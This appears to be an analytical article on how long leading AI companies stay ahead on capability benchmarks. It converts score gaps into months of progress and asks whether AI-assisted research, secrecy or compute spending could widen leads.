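Releases became more frequent at about the time leads became shorter. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google improved on their own best scores a combined five times between GPT-4's release and the end of 2023, or about once every 175 days per company. In 2024 they did so 11 times, or about once every 100 days per company. Since the start of 2025 the interval has been about 80 days. The 2023 figure is rough because Epoch has no scores for several of that year's models.

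If the companies had been equal, almost every release that beat its company's own record would also have taken first place overall. In the same data, from the start of 2024 to September 2026, 12 of OpenAI's 13 such releases did so, compared with three of Anthropic's 12 and two of Google's nine. Good timing alone therefore does not explain OpenAI's advantage. Some of the 12 were its more expensive Pro versions, but OpenAI would have led on the same dates without them.

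### Converting points into months

A lead measured in days depends on how fast everyone is improving. A gap in ECI points can be converted into time with this formula:

months behind = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

A five-point gap amounted to ten months of progress before reasoning models, when scores rose about 6 points a year. Scores later rose about 14 points a year, so the same gap now amounts to a little over four months.

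The next table applies the formula to five moments when one company was ahead. It uses 6 points a year for 2023 and 14 for the rest. The last column shows the time from the same date until another company released a model that matched the leader.

| Date | Leader and closest rival | Gap in points | Gap in months | Time until a rival matched the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2023 | GPT-4, Claude 2 | 6.7 | 13 | 7.7 months |
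| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 months |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, Grok 4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 months |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 months |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.7 | probably 2.8 months |

OpenAI's lead was almost as large in April 2026 as in July 2023 when measured in points, but it had shrunk by more than half when measured in months. The lead in points is more useful to a customer comparing two products today, while the lead in months is better for judging how long a company can expect to stay ahead.

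Even so, the conversion predicts individual cases poorly. Anthropic closed the five-month gap of April 2026 in less than seven weeks because it already had a stronger model that it had not made generally available.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 describes three ways to convert a gap in scores into a delay. The first is to find the last leader that scored below the trailing model, which overstates the delay. The second is to find the first leader that scored above it, which understates the delay. The third is to fit a smooth line through the leaders. scaling01 prefers the line because it treats both sides alike and shows whether a gap is growing, but admits that it depends on the kind of curve and can hide a change in the trend.

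On 23 April 2026, for example, Anthropic's best model on general sale was Claude Opus 4.7, with 155.9 points. The last leader to score below that was GPT-5.2 Pro, released 133 days earlier, and the first to score above it was GPT-5.3 Codex, released 77 days earlier. Epoch's line through the leading reasoning models had passed 155.9 about 108 days earlier. By these methods, Anthropic was between two and a half and four and a half months behind. The formula gives five months because it compares Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro, which was above the line.

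Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months. Converting points to months at a constant rate can evidently be wrong by a factor of nearly two, so an argument shouldn't rely on it alone.

The latest lead has to be measured on a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on it in November 2026 with 65 points, five ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about a week later and scored 62, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). That cut Anthropic's lead to three points.

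This index and ECI use different scales, so the ECI rate of 14 points a year does not apply here. The top score on the current version of the index rose from 57, for GPT-6 Astra in early September, to 65 about ten weeks later. At that pace, five points correspond to about six weeks of progress, and three points to a little under four weeks.

OpenAI did overtake Anthropic on some other tests that week. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. It also reports that Astra's pass rate on a set of legal assignments was more than double Fable 5.2's. OpenAI chose these comparisons itself, and Mynavi News notes that the first one leaves out nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable 5.2.

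Price leads can disappear just as quickly. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two new models, scored 57 on the index at $1.01 a task. The original Astra had reached that level in September at $6.24.

### Whether AI-assisted research could widen leads again

So far, rivals have caught up with every leader. That could change if the leading company's own models speed up its research, because a better model would then help the company build the next one sooner.

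In early 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted that such a feedback loop would decide which company led. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* considered the three companies effectively tied on the quality of their models. It ranked five AI companies on models, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research. Google had the best average rank, 2.0, compared with 2.6 for Anthropic and 2.8 for OpenAI. But FutureSearch picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year because it gave more weight to talent and automation, in which it ranked Anthropic first. It also thought Google was oddly slow to use coding agents in its own work, although it had only anecdotal evidence for this.

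Later evidence makes the idea more plausible. METR, which found faster progress at Anthropic in October 2026, saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Globaia. METR considered the risk of further acceleration significant. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it acknowledged that it might be missing some.

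The strongest reason for doubt is that making researchers more productive does not speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic's staff claimed that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered this too high, partly because METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true figure at about 1.6. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply, so Todd concluded that a 1.6-fold rise in productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

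Even a small speed advantage would matter if only one company had it. A company progressing at 1.2 times its rivals' pace would build a lead of 73 days in one year. In the model of staggered releases, where each company releases a new model every 80 days, that would be enough to keep the faster company permanently in first place. If its rivals meanwhile sped up 1.15-fold, it would gain only about 16 days, too little to show in the ranking.

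Copying also limits how far a faster company can pull away. A rough formula for the monthly change in its lead is:

change in lead = a − m × h

Here h is the lead in months, a is the company's advantage in research speed, and m is the share of the lead that rivals erase each month by copying. With a at 0.2 and m at 0.1, the lead levels off at two months, because copying then removes 0.2 months of lead every month, as much as the company gains. To keep growing, the lead would itself have to make the company faster. If each month of lead adds k to its speed advantage, a becomes k × h, and the lead grows without limit when k is larger than m. People who disagree about whether one company will pull far ahead in effect disagree about whether k will exceed m, and nobody has measured either number well.

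Secrecy would lower m. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, its own researchers could use the model while rivals had little chance to study it. If companies use their best models internally for longer before selling them, they can benefit from a lead without showing competitors what is possible.

However, Anthropic's rivals are adopting coding agents too. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. This doesn't measure what the researchers achieve with the agents, but it makes it unlikely that only Anthropic will benefit from automation.

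Computing power could widen leads too. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of the five companies on computing power and predicted that this would not slow it down much, but that ranking is now out of date. Epoch AI now finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If Anthropic later gains a lead that looks like the result of automation, better-funded experiments could therefore explain some of it. Todd raised the same possibility for Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. That price suggests that it was about five times as large, and Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that rate.

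Anthropic, FutureSearch's pick, ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index at the start of December 2026. But its three-point lead over OpenAI equaled less than four weeks of progress, and ordinary differences in release dates can easily produce a lead of that size.
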